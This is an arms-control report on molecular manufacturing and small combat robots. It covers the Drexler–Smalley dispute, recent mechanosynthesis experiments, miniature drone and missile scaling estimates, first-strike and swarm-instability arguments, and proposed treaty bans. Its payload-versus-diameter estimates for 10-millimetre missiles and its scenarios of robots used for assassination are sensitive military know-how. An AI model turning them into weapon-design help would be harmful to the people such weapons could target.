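# Arms control for molecular manufacturing: banning small combat robots and the surveillance a ban would need

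## What are molecular manufacturing and small combat robots?

Molecular manufacturing is a proposed way of building products by using programmed machines to place molecules with atomic precision. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler outlined it in a 1981 paper and popularized it in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. Nobody has built such a system. Small combat robots are armed uncrewed machines much smaller than ordinary military vehicles, ranging from the size of a hand to the size of an insect or smaller. Armed drones a few tens of centimetres across already exist, but there are no published reports of armed machines the size of an insect. This report discusses the two subjects together because molecular manufacturing, if it worked, could produce very small weapons cheaply and in enormous numbers.

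Since the 1990s a small group of physicists, disarmament researchers and nanotechnology writers has asked whether states could ban such weapons before they exist. Preventive arms control means limits that states agree on before anyone acquires or deploys a weapon, often starting at development or testing. Such an agreement depends on verification, the methods parties use to check that the others are keeping the rules. One method is on-site inspection, in which inspectors visit a military or civilian site under treaty rights. Verification is harder when a technology is dual use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses, as almost every part of a small drone does.

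### Two meanings of nanotechnology

Most of what is called nanotechnology has little to do with Drexler's proposal. In *Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control*, Altmann (2005), a physicist and peace researcher at Dortmund, defines the field as work on structures between 0.1 and 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre), or from the size of a single atom to that of a large molecule. The first products on his list are magnetic disk heads, catalysts and particles for cosmetics. *The Security Implications of Nanotechnology* (Ibrügger 2005), a draft report for the NATO Parliamentary Assembly, adds sunscreens and tennis rackets. The makers of these products produce very fine powders, fibres or layers in bulk, without choosing where each atom goes.

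Drexler used the word "nanotechnology" more narrowly in the mid-1980s, for a future industry based on assemblers. When others began applying the word to products such as sunscreen, he renamed his own goal "molecular manufacturing". An assembler is a hypothetical programmable molecular machine that builds other structures, possibly including copies of itself. It would work by mechanosynthesis, carrying a reactive molecule to a chosen spot and pressing it into place so that a chemical bond forms only there. In a flask, by contrast, molecules drift and react wherever they collide. Altmann compares the assembler to the ribosome, the part of a living cell that reads a genetic code, picks amino acids out of the surrounding fluid and joins them into a protein.

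Molecular manufacturing would matter economically and militarily because assemblers could copy themselves. If every assembler builds another in each generation, the number keeps doubling, and one machine becomes more than a billion after thirty generations. The machines would switch to making the intended product only after this copying.

Drexler's later designs replace the free-roaming assembler with the nanofactory, a self-contained machine, perhaps the size of a desktop, that could make finished products and more nanofactories. Inside it, the smallest devices would join molecules into small parts, and conveyors would carry these to larger devices that would fit them together into larger parts until the product was complete. Ibrügger calls this "convergent assembly" and in 2005 thought it more plausible than swarms of self-copying robots.

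A system can have some of these abilities without the others. Ventura (2026) points out in *Engines of Creation at 40* that a molecular motor need not be an assembler, an assembler need not be able to build everything, and a factory need not copy itself. Laboratories have had working molecular machines for years, but the self-copying factory is still only theoretical.

### Drexler and Smalley

The best-known objection came from Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, the hollow carbon molecules. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he argued that an assembler would need tiny "fingers" to control every atom taking part in a reaction. Because the fingers would themselves be made of atoms, he said, they would be too fat to fit around the reaction site and too sticky to let go of what they held.

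Drexler replied in an open letter. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) presented the full exchange in *Chemical & Engineering News*. Drexler wrote that none of his designs contained such fingers. He argued that a machine does not need to hold each atom of a reacting molecule separately, because the atoms stay bonded to their neighbours. It only has to bring the whole molecule to the right place at the right angle. He added that enzymes and ribosomes do this without fingers.

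Smalley objected that an assembler using something like enzymes must work in water, and that water-based chemistry cannot make silicon crystals, steel, or most of the materials of modern technology. An assembler that worked without water, he wrote, would need a kind of chemistry that nobody has. Drexler answered that nanofactories would contain no enzymes. Positioning the molecules would do the job that solvents and random motion do in a flask, and would suppress side reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart. He expected a million or more synthetic steps a second, as reliable as digital switching in a computer. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together will produce a reaction, but usually not the one you want, and that the list of reactions that work reliably this way would be "a very, very short list".

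By the end, Drexler and Smalley were closer than their tone suggests. Both accepted that fingers gripping single atoms would fail. They still disagreed about how many useful reactions positioning alone can steer, which is a question for experiment. In a further letter in June 2004, reproduced in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler wrote that he had heard of scientists who shared Smalley's conclusion, but of none willing to endorse the claim that controlled synthesis needs water. Drexler co-founded the Foresight Institute, so this is one party's account. Altmann, who had no stake in the dispute, thought the exchange had clarified little. He knew of no refereed paper that criticised the basic concept, and since the concept did not obviously break any law of nature, he recommended treating it as possible in principle.

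### Atom by atom in 2025 and 2026

Researchers are now testing part of the argument in the laboratory. The most direct work comes from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company that wants to sell atomically precise manufacturing and has support from the Canadian government. Ralph Merkle, whose calculations Drexler cited against Smalley, co-authored the work.

A scanning tunnelling microscope normally maps a surface with a very sharp metal tip. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, reversed this arrangement by putting a flat silicon chip where the tip would be and scattering tall, upright molecules on the surface facing it. Each molecule serves as a probe that images the chip and as a tool that can add atoms to it or remove them.

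In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) used this method to place carbon at 4 kelvin. They first knocked two hydrogen atoms off the chip to leave a pair of reactive spots. They then used a voltage to strip a protective iodine atom from a tool molecule, exposing two carbon atoms at its end. They lined the tool up with the spots, set the voltage to zero and closed the gap in steps of 50 picometres, less than half the length of the carbon pair, and a carbon atom bonded to the silicon. When they pulled back, the bond between the carbon and the tool broke, and the pair stayed on the chip. The voltage stayed at zero during the approach and retraction, so mechanical motion alone drove the reaction, which is what Drexler meant by mechanosynthesis.

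Placing a single pair of carbon atoms worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 percent. The hardest step, lengthening a carbon chain right beside another, worked in 27 of 32 attempts. The largest pattern was an X of nine pairs, or 18 atoms.

These yields are good for a laboratory but poor for a factory. If every step succeeds 93 percent of the time and nobody corrects mistakes, nine steps in a row come out right about half the time, and a hundred less than once in a thousand tries. The companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), offers some hope of greater reliability. The team worked on bare silicon, where the same tool sometimes left its carbon behind and sometimes pulled a silicon atom out, about equally often. They then redesigned the tool, chiefly by replacing one germanium atom with carbon, and it removed silicon in all 163 attempts, 100 of them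 at the less extreme temperature of 77 kelvin. With it they removed about ten atoms in sequence to draw an L, and in one case they removed a stray atom left by an earlier step.

The results partly support each side of the old dispute. Controlled synthesis on dry surfaces in a vacuum works for some reactions, so Smalley was wrong if he meant that it always needs water. But the only reactions proven so far are adding carbon pairs and removing silicon or hydrogen. Smalley doubted that the range of reactions would grow much, and that question remains open.

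Other groups are using AI to automate the slow handwork. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) presents the US Department of Energy's account of a system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. An image-recognition program finds the molecules, and a second program, trained by rewarding moves that end near the target, decides how to drag them. Over 25 hours and about 900 moves, the system arranged 37 molecules in a honeycomb, taking about a minute per move, while a person occasionally stepped in to repair the tip. The molecules are carbon monoxide on copper, as *Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States* (2025) explains. The system slides them into position without building up a bonded solid, so the work is related to mechanosynthesis but is not an example of it. *Physics-Grounded Simulation Enables Zero-Shot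 Molecular and Reaction Analysis in Scanning Tunneling Microscopy* (2026) also cites a 2026 experiment in which deep learning drove reactions on gold with single-bond selectivity.

AI of this kind saves operators' time and could shorten the search for better tools, but it does not by itself close the gap in scale. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, and no single microscope, however fast, could place that many. Only vast numbers of machines working in parallel could, and a nanofactory is meant to provide them. In December 2026, Ventura still describes the nanofactory as a long-term goal.

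### Small robots without molecular manufacturing

Very small robots do not require molecular manufacturing. Altmann expected that ordinary progress in sensors, motors and computing could in principle shrink a robot to below a millimetre, and he also considered hybrids in which engineers fit controls to a living insect or rat. Molecular manufacturing would be needed to make robots whose working parts are single molecules, to make robots that copy themselves, or to produce capable machines in quantities that no ordinary factory could match. Drexler warned in 1986 that a state with replicating assemblers could quickly build advanced weapons in large numbers.

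Today's drones come from ordinary miniaturisation, much of it done for smartphones. *Small and Very Small Armed Aircraft and Missiles* (Altmann and Suter, 2023) lists a complete controller board of 2.2 grams, a satellite-navigation receiver with antenna of 8 grams, and a camera measuring 1 by 1 by 2.4 millimetres. All are civilian goods that anyone can buy. Radar is bulkier, since a range of around 200 metres seems to need a body about 60 millimetres across, but a small drone can do without it.

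The smallest helicopter-type machine in Altmann and Suter's survey was the Black Hornet PRS, which many armed forces use for scouting. It weighs 33 grams, is 16.8 centimetres long, and flies for 25 minutes within a radio range of 2 kilometres. It carries cameras but no weapon. The Crazyflie 2.1, a civilian quadcopter 9 centimetres across, can lift 15 grams but flies for only 7 minutes. The DelFly Micro, which has flapping wings, weighs 3 grams, including 0.6 grams for its camera and radio, and researchers have flown other flapping-wing machines that weigh far less than one gram. Such wings are fragile, though, and Altmann and Suter doubted that a militarily useful armed version would appear within a decade. A 2009 US Air Force animation showed an insect-sized drone attacking a person, but they found no sign that anyone had built it.

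Armed drones are bigger. The survey covers 129 types of aircraft from 27 countries, and all 20 of the armed ones measure between 20 centimetres and 2 metres. Twenty centimetres also appears in proposals for a treaty threshold. For the ten armed drones with published figures, the weapon made up 11 to 31 percent of the take-off mass, with an average of 19 percent. At that average, a drone as heavy as the Black Hornet could carry a weapon of about 6 grams.

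Energy is the main limit on small drones. Lithium-ion batteries stored 90 watt-hours per kilogram in 1991 and nearly 300 in 2019, which is close to what their chemistry allows. A large American consortium is aiming for 500 with newer types. Doubling the capacity would double a drone's range, or let designers halve the battery and carry more, but Altmann and Suter did not expect it to change much for drones of a few centimetres. Radio also drains the battery, which gives designers a reason to let the drone act without a link to its operator, whatever armed forces may prefer. If the drone is armed, removing the link makes it an autonomous weapon system, one that selects and attacks targets without a further human decision once somebody has activated it.

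### What a 10-millimetre missile could carry

Missiles show most clearly what shrinking does to a weapon. Altmann and Suter treat the missile as a plain cylinder. Its mass is then

m = ρ × π × (l/d) × d³ / 4

where ρ is the average density, d the diameter and l/d the ratio of length to diameter. From nine existing missiles, all between 37 and 44 millimetres across, they took an average density of 2.1 grams per cubic centimetre and a length about 15 times the diameter. A missile 2 centimetres in diameter then has a volume of 94 cubic centimetres and weighs about 200 grams. At 1 centimetre the volume falls to 12 cubic centimetres and the mass to about 25 grams. Halving the diameter divides the mass by eight, because the length shrinks along with the width.

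Payload makes up 50 to 75 percent of a small missile's launch mass. Propellant takes 5 to 30 percent, and the casing and other fixed parts take about 20 percent. The propellant share follows from the rocket equation as 1 − exp(−v/u), where v is the speed the missile must reach, typically 100 to 700 metres per second for small missiles, and u is the speed of its exhaust gas, a little over 2 kilometres per second.

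| Diameter | Launch mass, average missile | Launch mass, lightest and heaviest build | Payload, average missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 mm | 1.6 kg | 0.7–3.7 kg | 0.8–1.2 kg |
| 20 mm | 200 g | 90–460 g | 100–150 g |
| 10 mm | 25 g | 11–57 g | 12–19 g |

The bottom row is probably too generous. A motor casing has to withstand the pressure of the burning fuel, so it cannot keep getting thinner as the missile shrinks. Altmann and Suter estimate that a wall 0.5 to 1 millimetre thick reduces the fuel volume of a 10-millimetre missile by 10 to 19 percent, but their own formula gives 19 to 36 percent for that diameter. The lower figures match a 20-millimetre missile. The correction strengthens their conclusion that the practical limit is around 10 millimetres.

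Ordinary armour will often stop a weapon of a dozen grams, according to the project page at TU Dortmund University, where Altmann and Suter did their work. To do militarily significant damage, such weapons would have to be very precise, hit soft spots such as antennas and sensors, and attack in large numbers. Much less is enough against people without protection.

Precise guidance adds weight. One guidance unit sold as good enough for tactical weapons weighs around 60 grams, more than twice as much as the whole 10-millimetre missile. Much lighter, less accurate sensors like those in phones might be enough for a flight of a few seconds, and Altmann and Suter expect the better units to shrink, but they leave the question open.

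Eight of the 10-millimetre missiles carry the load of one 20-millimetre missile, and around 64 carry that of one 40-millimetre missile. Armed forces have begun to practise with large numbers of drones. The United States flew 103 small unarmed Perdix drones as a coordinated swarm in 2016 and tested attack and defence with 40 armed quadcopters in 2022, while China launched 48 armed drones from a single truck in 2020. Altmann and Suter saw two obstacles to going much further. The first was the software needed to coordinate a swarm against an enemy who reacts. The second was cheap mass production, since 3-D printing, which was used to make Perdix, was still useful mainly for prototypes and short runs. Molecular manufacturing is relevant to small weapons mainly because a working nanofactory would remove this second obstacle, and less because it could shrink the weapons further.

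### How earlier forecasts fared

In a 2006 book, Altmann listed 30 areas of possible military use for nanotechnology and gave rough dates for their arrival. When he reviewed the list in 2017, about a third of the estimates had turned out roughly right. The rest had all been too early, and he made them five to ten years later. He saw no reason to change the list itself or his choice of the eight most dangerous applications, which include small robots, small missiles and autonomous weapons.

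That record covers nanotechnology in the broad sense. Molecular manufacturing has no comparable set of dates to check. As Ventura recalls, Drexler and two co-authors answered "No one knows" when they discussed its timing in a 1991 book.

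## Why restrict these weapons before they exist?

States usually negotiate limits on weapons they already have and fear. The main argument for acting earlier is that some weapons could upset the military balance faster than diplomats could respond. Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, made this argument for molecular manufacturing in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), which he wrote as a draft for a talk. He reasoned from assumed abilities of the technology, without experiments or simulations, so the paper's value depends on how well each step of the argument holds.

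Gubrud borrowed the ideas of arms race stability and crisis stability from Cold War nuclear strategy. An arms race is stable when neither side expects to gain much by speeding up, because the other will match it, and unstable when a sudden surge could bring a large advantage. Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first during a confrontation.

An arms race can make crises more dangerous, and fear of attack can drive an arms race. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, give the example of missiles that carry several separately aimed warheads. The nuclear arms race produced these missiles, which gave each side more reason to fear losing its own missiles on the ground and to launch them on the first warning. Fear of a surprise attack also led both sides to build missile submarines.

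### From fast production to a first strike

In 1997 the United States spent nearly as much on its armed forces as the rest of the world combined, and Gubrud thought expense was the main thing keeping other countries from matching it. Machines that copy themselves would remove this restraint. He judged that most countries have enough raw materials for an arsenal many times larger than any in history, and he doubted governments would leave this capacity unused for long. One would begin building cautiously, and others would notice and respond in kind.

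The next step concerns time. Gubrud supposed that a self-copying machine might need as little as 15 minutes to make a copy of itself. The first machines would multiply for some hours and then build more specialised machinery, which would make the weapons. The whole build-up might take about a day. During the copying stage the number of machines doubles every 15 minutes, so a country that starts one cycle late has half as many as its rival. In general,

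lead = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

One gram of machinery that doubles every 15 minutes would grow to about 1.1 million tonnes in ten hours, after 40 doublings, if matter and energy allow. A side that started an hour after its rival would be four doublings behind and outnumbered 16 to 1. Gubrud thought that even a lead of a few to one might be enough for a successful first strike. A government that suspected its rival of having started therefore could not safely wait for proof.

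He then considered what would happen once both sides had built up their forces. Borders keep armies apart on land, but at sea and in orbit the small sensors and weapons of both sides would mix, and a missile submarine could no longer hide in water full of cheap sensors. An attacker could send out a coded order in advance and have every weapon strike its nearest opponent at the same instant. The alarm could travel no faster than light, and the victim's machines would need time to process it. If the devices are spread evenly through a volume, a thousandfold increase in their number cuts the average distance between them to a tenth. Shorter distances reduce the time a strike takes and increase the advantage of going first.

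Gubrud concluded from these steps that evenly matched rivals with this technology could not keep a stable armed peace. He proposed remedies ranging from monitored limits on production to a single international security system.

### What the result depends on

The doubling time matters most. The figures below apply the formula to slower machines.

| Doubling time | Lead after a one-hour delay | Lead after a one-week delay | Time from one gram to a million tonnes |
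|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16 to 1 | growth stops first | 10 hours |
| 1 day | 1.03 to 1 | 128 to 1 | 40 days |
| 30 days | 1.001 to 1 | 1.18 to 1 | 3.3 years |
| 1 year | about equal | 1.01 to 1 | 40 years |

The danger depends on how the doubling time compares with the time a rival needs to detect a build-up and make a decision. A doubling time of a month would give governments years to notice the build-up, argue about it and respond, while a doubling time of a day would force them to react within days. Nobody has yet measured a doubling time, but Gubrud expected the first systems to be slower than his example and to need more energy, more specialised materials and special facilities such as vats of fluid.

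Energy is also a severe limit. In the last doubling of the ten-hour example, the machines would have to assemble more than half a million tonnes in 15 minutes. If each kilogram took 20 megajoules, about what making steel takes today, this would need around 12 terawatts, more than three times the average output of all the world's power stations. A single country would run short of power several doublings earlier, unless its machines had also built new power plants.

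Such a limit makes a head start temporary. Once the leader has used up its matter and energy, it stops growing, and a rival with equal resources that began an hour late catches up an hour later. Only a government ready to strike within that hour could use the 16-to-1 lead. This makes the arms race less decisive but the crisis more dangerous, since the leader knows that its advantage will soon end.

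Gubrud also assumed rough equality between the rivals. If one country is years ahead, the race isn't close, and the leader can disarm the others or dictate terms to them. He thought this unlikely, because gaining even a few years' lead would cost a great deal and others could follow more cheaply. Small inequalities, however, strengthen his argument. Suppose two sides start together, but one side's machines copy themselves in 15 minutes and the other's in 16. After ten hours the faster side is ahead by almost 6 to 1. Neither could be sure beforehand which was faster, and a country that suspected it was slower would have a reason to start early and in secret.

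The argument does not depend on assemblers. Gubrud wrote that people limited the pace of weapons production during the Cold War because they tire, make mistakes and resist. If AI could replace them at every stage from the mine to the battlefield, the industrial system could in principle copy itself. Information technology alone might then lead to "essentially the same dilemmas". He accepted that ordinary factories would copy themselves much more slowly than assemblers, which weakens the parallel. If an automated economy doubles in a year, a side that starts a month late is only about 6 percent behind. Automated factories could still drive a long arms race, but governments would not have to react within hours.

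Gubrud's worst case was assemblers arriving after advanced AI. AI could then speed up their design, and the move from the first working machine to mass production might be too quick to control. AI has advanced much further than assemblers since 1997, so advanced AI now looks more likely to come first.

### Swarms that react too fast

A crisis can become unstable even if neither side can produce weapons rapidly. Altmann and Sauer describe two swarms of autonomous drones facing each other at close range while their governments are on the edge of war. The software on each side has a fraction of a second to determine whether the other has attacked, and waiting may mean losing the swarm. Sunlight mistaken for a rocket flame, a sudden manoeuvre or a malfunction could start the shooting. Nobody could rehearse the encounter beforehand, because the outcome depends on how the two sides' programs react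 to each other.

Altmann and Sauer compare this with the false alarms of the Cold War, when sunlight on clouds and a training tape loaded by accident both looked like nuclear attacks. Ballistic missiles would have taken 10 to 30 minutes to arrive, which gave people time to check. They also point to the New York "flash crash" of May 2010, in which high-speed trading programs helped cause a collapse in share prices. Automatic safeguards imposed on all traders suspended trading and stopped the slide, but no authority can impose such safeguards on two hostile armies.

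These are analogies, and no one knows how often real swarms would misread each other. Altmann and Sauer also accept that the mechanism works only when both sides have such weapons. Armed forces have their own reason to keep people in control, since autonomous weapons could destroy friendly units faster than anyone could intervene. Even so, this version of the argument depends on far less new technology than Gubrud's.

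### Testing small robots against Altmann's criteria

A weapon can be worth restricting even if it would never start a war between great powers. Altmann therefore judges new military technologies by a wider set of criteria, in three groups:

- **Law and treaties:** whether the weapon would undermine arms-control agreements, break the laws of war, or be useful for weapons of mass destruction.
- **Stability:** whether it would make crises more dangerous, start an arms race, or spread easily to other countries and groups.
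- **People and society:** whether it would endanger people, the environment, political life or services such as water and electricity, mostly in peacetime.

Small armed robots do badly on every group of criteria. A robot that lies in wait could act as a landmine but fall outside the treaty definition of a mine because it moves. It would also have to tell soldiers from civilians and recognise people who were wounded or trying to surrender. In 2005 Altmann thought machines would be unable to do this for at least a decade.

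Small combat robots threaten stability because a government could hide them in another country before any fighting, beside sensors, communications equipment or weapon controls. If that country found a few of them, it could not easily tell whether they were there to spy or to attack. States have traditionally tolerated peacetime spying, as Gubrud noted, but finding these robots might be a country's last warning before they disarmed it, so its commanders would have good reason to assume an attack was coming.

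Altmann thought the main danger to civilians was murder at close quarters. A small enough robot could enter a house through an open window or under a door, then inject a sleeping person with a drug, fire a small projectile or set off a charge next to the body. Investigators might find it very hard to trace the sender, which would make such robots attractive to assassins and terrorists. An unarmed robot could carry poison into a building or damage a vital part of a power or water system. Altmann expected people to respond with seals and detectors, but thought many would still feel watched and unsafe.

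The criteria serve as a list of warnings and do not settle whether a ban is worthwhile. Altmann's 2005 summary gives only the negative findings, and he acknowledged that some of the scoring was arbitrary. He weighed the benefits separately, when considering possible limits. He also thought that small robots might disappoint armies because of their short range, low speed and tiny payloads. This makes a ban easier for armies to accept, but it also weakens the claim that the robots would upset the military balance. The danger to individuals is more plausible, since a few grams of explosive can kill an unprotected person.

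Altmann argued that a treaty between states would also protect against terrorists, because they were unlikely to develop such weapons themselves and would get them from the military programmes of advanced countries. Later events weakened this argument. Altmann and Sauer reported that by 2017 Hamas, Hezbollah and the Islamic State had all used armed drones, and they thought armed groups might be able to build crude autonomous weapons with existing technology. Limits on armies cannot stop terrorists from building weapons out of shop-bought parts, but they could still help keep terrorists from getting robots that only an advanced laboratory can make, which for now include any armed machine the size of an insect.

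Gubrud and Altmann wrote *Anticipating military nanotechnology* (Altmann and Gubrud, 2004) together, so their views are not independent. They argued in that paper that all sides would be safer if states reliably and verifiably contained the more dangerous applications.

### Nuclear weapons may still deter

Gubrud's argument is weakest on nuclear weapons. A country losing the production race could threaten to use its existing warheads, and a 16-to-1 lead in robots would not protect its rival's cities. No machine survives inside a nuclear fireball, and Gubrud expected early nanosystems to be especially sensitive to radiation.

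He described several ways in which advanced nanotechnology might remove this threat. A country could dig deep shelters for its whole population, build interceptors in almost any number, or send insect-sized saboteurs to disable the warheads before a war. He admitted that these plans assume the opponent does not respond, when a threatened state could hide its warheads better and build more of them. The world had made about 125,000 nuclear weapons by 1997, and he thought that a country with the resources of the United States could produce hundreds of thousands using only conventional technology.

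His closing claim that "deterrence will become obsolete" therefore goes further than his own analysis, which suggests that nuclear weapons might still prevent all-out war, but only with much larger arsenals. Such weapons would do less to prevent fighting at sea or in space, where a commander might hope to keep a war limited.

Mike Treder, co-founder of the think tank Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, gave other reasons in *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology* (2005) to doubt that the Cold War balance would carry over. Nuclear weapons need large research and industrial programmes, which other countries can track. With molecular manufacturing, a country could test designs cheaply and then produce weapons in vast numbers overnight, so its neighbours could not know how strong it would soon be. More countries would probably have such weapons than have nuclear ones. Treder also expected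 trade to shrink as countries made their own goods, removing another reason to stay at peace. He conceded that uncertainty about an enemy's strength could make governments more cautious, but thought it could equally tempt them to strike first.

### Defence in place of a ban

Drexler preferred defence to prohibition. In *Engines of Creation* he was mainly concerned with dangerous replicators, self-copying machines that might spread by accident or by design. He proposed "active shields", automated defences made of nanomachines that would find and destroy replicators much as white blood cells attack bacteria. Engineers would build both new threats and new defences in sealed laboratories and test them against each other until the defences won reliably.

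His confidence came partly from biology. After a billion years of competition, living things still hold off viruses and bacteria, though with many failures. Defenders also generally have the advantage of fighting on prepared ground that they know well, with large reserves to draw on. AI might give them a further advantage. If automated engineering ran a million times faster than human engineers, defenders could do a million years' worth of design work in one year.

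Drexler recognised that a dangerous replicator is far simpler to design than a shield against it, just as a bacterium is simpler than an immune system, so the threat would come first. He expected whoever built the first assemblers, which he called the "leading force", to gain an overwhelming military advantage for a time. He thought the result of an open arms race between powers with assemblers would be hard to predict. If the outcome looked doubtful, the leading force would probably use its advantage to stop anyone else from catching up. The shields would then have to defend against only what attackers could gather in secret.

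Gubrud worried about that open race. He and Drexler disagree less about whether defence can work than about whether one side will get far enough ahead to build it in peace. Drexler's plan requires one power or alliance to dominate for a time, which other states would have strong reasons to resist.

Altmann listed possible countermeasures to small robots, including fine sieves over openings, guard robots and small missiles that attack approaching machines. He saw no sign that defence would dominate, and he expected counterattack and pre-emptive attack to remain important. But a defence against small robots need not be perfect, because a robot that gets through may kill a single person or break an antenna, whereas a nuclear missile can destroy a city. Defences could therefore protect an army well enough and still leave individuals exposed to assassination.

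Drexler also opposed attempts to suppress research. A ban in one country or alliance would let a more repressive state take the lead. Only policing "on a totalitarian scale" could stop development everywhere for good, and he considered such policing about as dangerous as the threat it was meant to prevent. A treaty that forbade particular weapons to all its members would avoid the first problem if the leading countries joined. Whether it would also avoid the need for totalitarian policing depends on how closely inspectors would have to look.

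### Is it too early?

Many people would say that regulating weapons nobody can build is a waste of effort. Kosal (2014), in *Military Applications of Nanotechnology*, observed that the predicted new class of nanotechnology weapons "remains to be realized" and wrote of "popular hyperbole" about self-replicating assemblers in the 1980s and 1990s. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation, was highly uncertain whether policy research on atomically precise manufacturing could be effective while experts disagreed about whether the technology was feasible. The objection has some force, since nobody has yet built an assembler and rules written for an imagined machine may fit the real one badly.

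Doubt about feasibility applies much more to assemblers than to small robots, which engineers are already shrinking by ordinary means. Even for assemblers, it is a poor reason to ignore the subject. Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, accept that atomically precise manufacturing does not exist and may never be feasible, but they assess its consequences because these could be dramatic if it works.

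Altmann's main argument is that limits are easier to agree on before armed forces depend on a weapon. The hydrogen bomb, the long-range ballistic missile and the missile with multiple warheads each made the Cold War more dangerous, and once states had deployed them, they found it very hard to agree on reductions. It is easier for a government to give up the option of having a weapon, while no country has a lead to protect, than to give up one it has already paid for and built its war plans around.

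These cases show that late limits are difficult, but not that early ones succeed. As an example of a successful early limit, Altmann and Sauer cite the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons, which states agreed on in advance and which left other uses of lasers alone. They saw a similar "window of opportunity" for autonomous weapons in 2017, when no clear division had yet formed between countries that had them and countries that did not. Such opportunities end as more countries develop a weapon. By their count, the number of countries developing remotely controlled armed drones rose from two in 2001 to ten in 2016. It is now late for preventive limits on armed drones the size of a hand or larger, but states could still limit insect-sized weapons before they exist.

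The harm done by acting too early depends on what states forbid. Banning weapons that nobody can yet build takes little away from anyone, but banning the underlying research could sacrifice large benefits. Treder opposed a research ban because he expected molecular manufacturing to relieve poverty, disease and pollution, though he was just as firmly against waiting to see what happens. In *New Technologies & Strategic Stability*, Chyba finds that arms control seems technically possible, though politically difficult, for some of the new dangers he examines, but that broad enabling technologies are hard to limit where the limits depend on effective verification. The potential loss of benefits and the difficulty of verification both favour rules about particular weapons over rules about nanotechnology or AI as a whole.

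The political obstacle to early action is harder to overcome. Companies and armed forces have a lasting interest in acquiring weapons. Gubrud thought that arms control has no natural supporters except a public that fears war, and that this fear is weakest in quiet times, when governments could most easily agree on limits.

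## What would a ban forbid?

Manufacturers and inspectors need a way to tell which machines a ban covers. The main proposals define banned machines by the scale at which they are engineered, by their size or by how they attack. Each definition includes some harmless machines and omits some dangerous ones.

### Howard's Inner Space Treaty

*Nanotechnology and Mass Destruction* (Howard, 2002) defines what to ban by the scale of the engineering. Sean Howard, who edited the journal *Disarmament Diplomacy*, mainly feared self-copying devices and new chemical and biological weapons. He sketched two versions of an "Inner Space Treaty" (inner space is the world of atoms and molecules), one to keep nanotechnology peaceful and one to end it. He thought states would have to choose, because the danger was either what people might do with the technology or the technology itself. He offered both texts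 only to start a debate.

The peaceful-uses draft follows the 1967 Outer Space Treaty almost article by article. All states would be free to explore inner space. Companies would need their government's authorisation and continuing supervision, and governments would be liable for damage that their country's nanotechnology did to others. States would report any dangerous nanotechnological object they discovered, and would open all their nanotechnology facilities to visitors from other member states who gave reasonable notice.

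Howard's draft goes further on weapons than its model, the Outer Space Treaty, which bans weapons of mass destruction from orbit and forbids military bases and weapons tests on the Moon and other celestial bodies. The draft would forbid states to develop, test or deploy "any type of nanotechnological weapon" anywhere, but would still let soldiers do peaceful research.

The comparison with outer space fails because few countries can put anything in outer space, while inner space is inside every object. Howard recognised that inspectors would face far more facilities than in space, about as many as in advanced biochemistry, and he asked who would decide which work was defensive and which was offensive.

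His draft also doesn't define a nanotechnological weapon. Elsewhere in the article he quotes a dictionary that puts the limit of nanotechnology at 100 nanometres, and most modern processors have parts smaller than that. If such a processor makes a weapon nanotechnological, the draft would outlaw nearly every new guided missile. Otherwise, it would permit an insect-sized armed drone built from ordinary chips and motors.

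Under the prohibition draft, states would promise never to engage in, support or encourage any nanotechnological exploration or engineering. A new Organisation for the Prohibition of Nanotechnology would monitor them and could refer offenders to the UN Security Council. Member states would have to accept inspections demanded by other members, called challenge inspections, but could complain to the organisation about malicious requests.

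Howard took the moral case for this version from the physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, who in 1949 called the hydrogen bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". He put those words in the preamble. He also drew on a 2000 essay by Bill Joy, co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy feared that Drexler's active shields could attack the living world, as a faulty immune system attacks its own body. He concluded that people should stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge.

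The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, made the main objection in a short notice, *Nanotechnology and Mass Destruction*. It said that the prohibition draft, if anyone could enforce it, would essentially halt all scientific and technological advance. The objection is largely right. Read literally, the draft would forbid making modern computer chips, many catalysts and many drugs. But "all" is too strong, since astronomers and geologists could continue much of their work. Howard himself noted that the draft's logic also led to abolishing nuclear energy and nuclear research. He expected governments to prefer regulation because they were already investing so much in nanotechnology.

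André Gsponer (2002), in *From the Lab to the Battlefield?*, supported an Inner Space Treaty but worried about gaps in it. Gsponer directed a small research institute in Geneva and wrote mainly about nuclear weapons. He thought self-copying nanorobots might never be feasible, but that the somewhat larger micro-robots military laboratories were seriously considering might be. He recalled that arms-control experts had assumed for thirty years that nobody would build missile defences because they would never work well enough, and then a government set out to build them. He wanted the treaty to cover every reasonable long-term application, which for small robots requires a rule that applies however the robot is made.

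### Altmann's size limit

Altmann proposed in 2005 a ban on all mobile artificial systems below a certain size, which states would set somewhere between 0.2 and 0.5 metres. The ban would apply on land, in water and in the air, and to civilians as well as armed forces. It would cover armed and unarmed machines, whether or not a person steered them, and partly living systems, such as an insect fitted with electronic controls.

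The prohibition would start at development, so an army could not build prototypes, but research would remain legal. Altmann and Suter later explained that preventive treaties usually leave research alone because nobody can predict its results, the results may have many uses, and checking laboratories, offices and computers would be extremely intrusive and costly. Under Altmann's rule, scientists could therefore continue to place single atoms, which Howard's prohibition would forbid.

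Altmann chose size and mobility as the criteria because an inspector can see both from the outside. Autonomy is harder to check because it depends on software, which the owner can change after the inspector leaves. Weapons may also be hard to recognise inside a very small machine, and Altmann considered small robots dangerous even without them.

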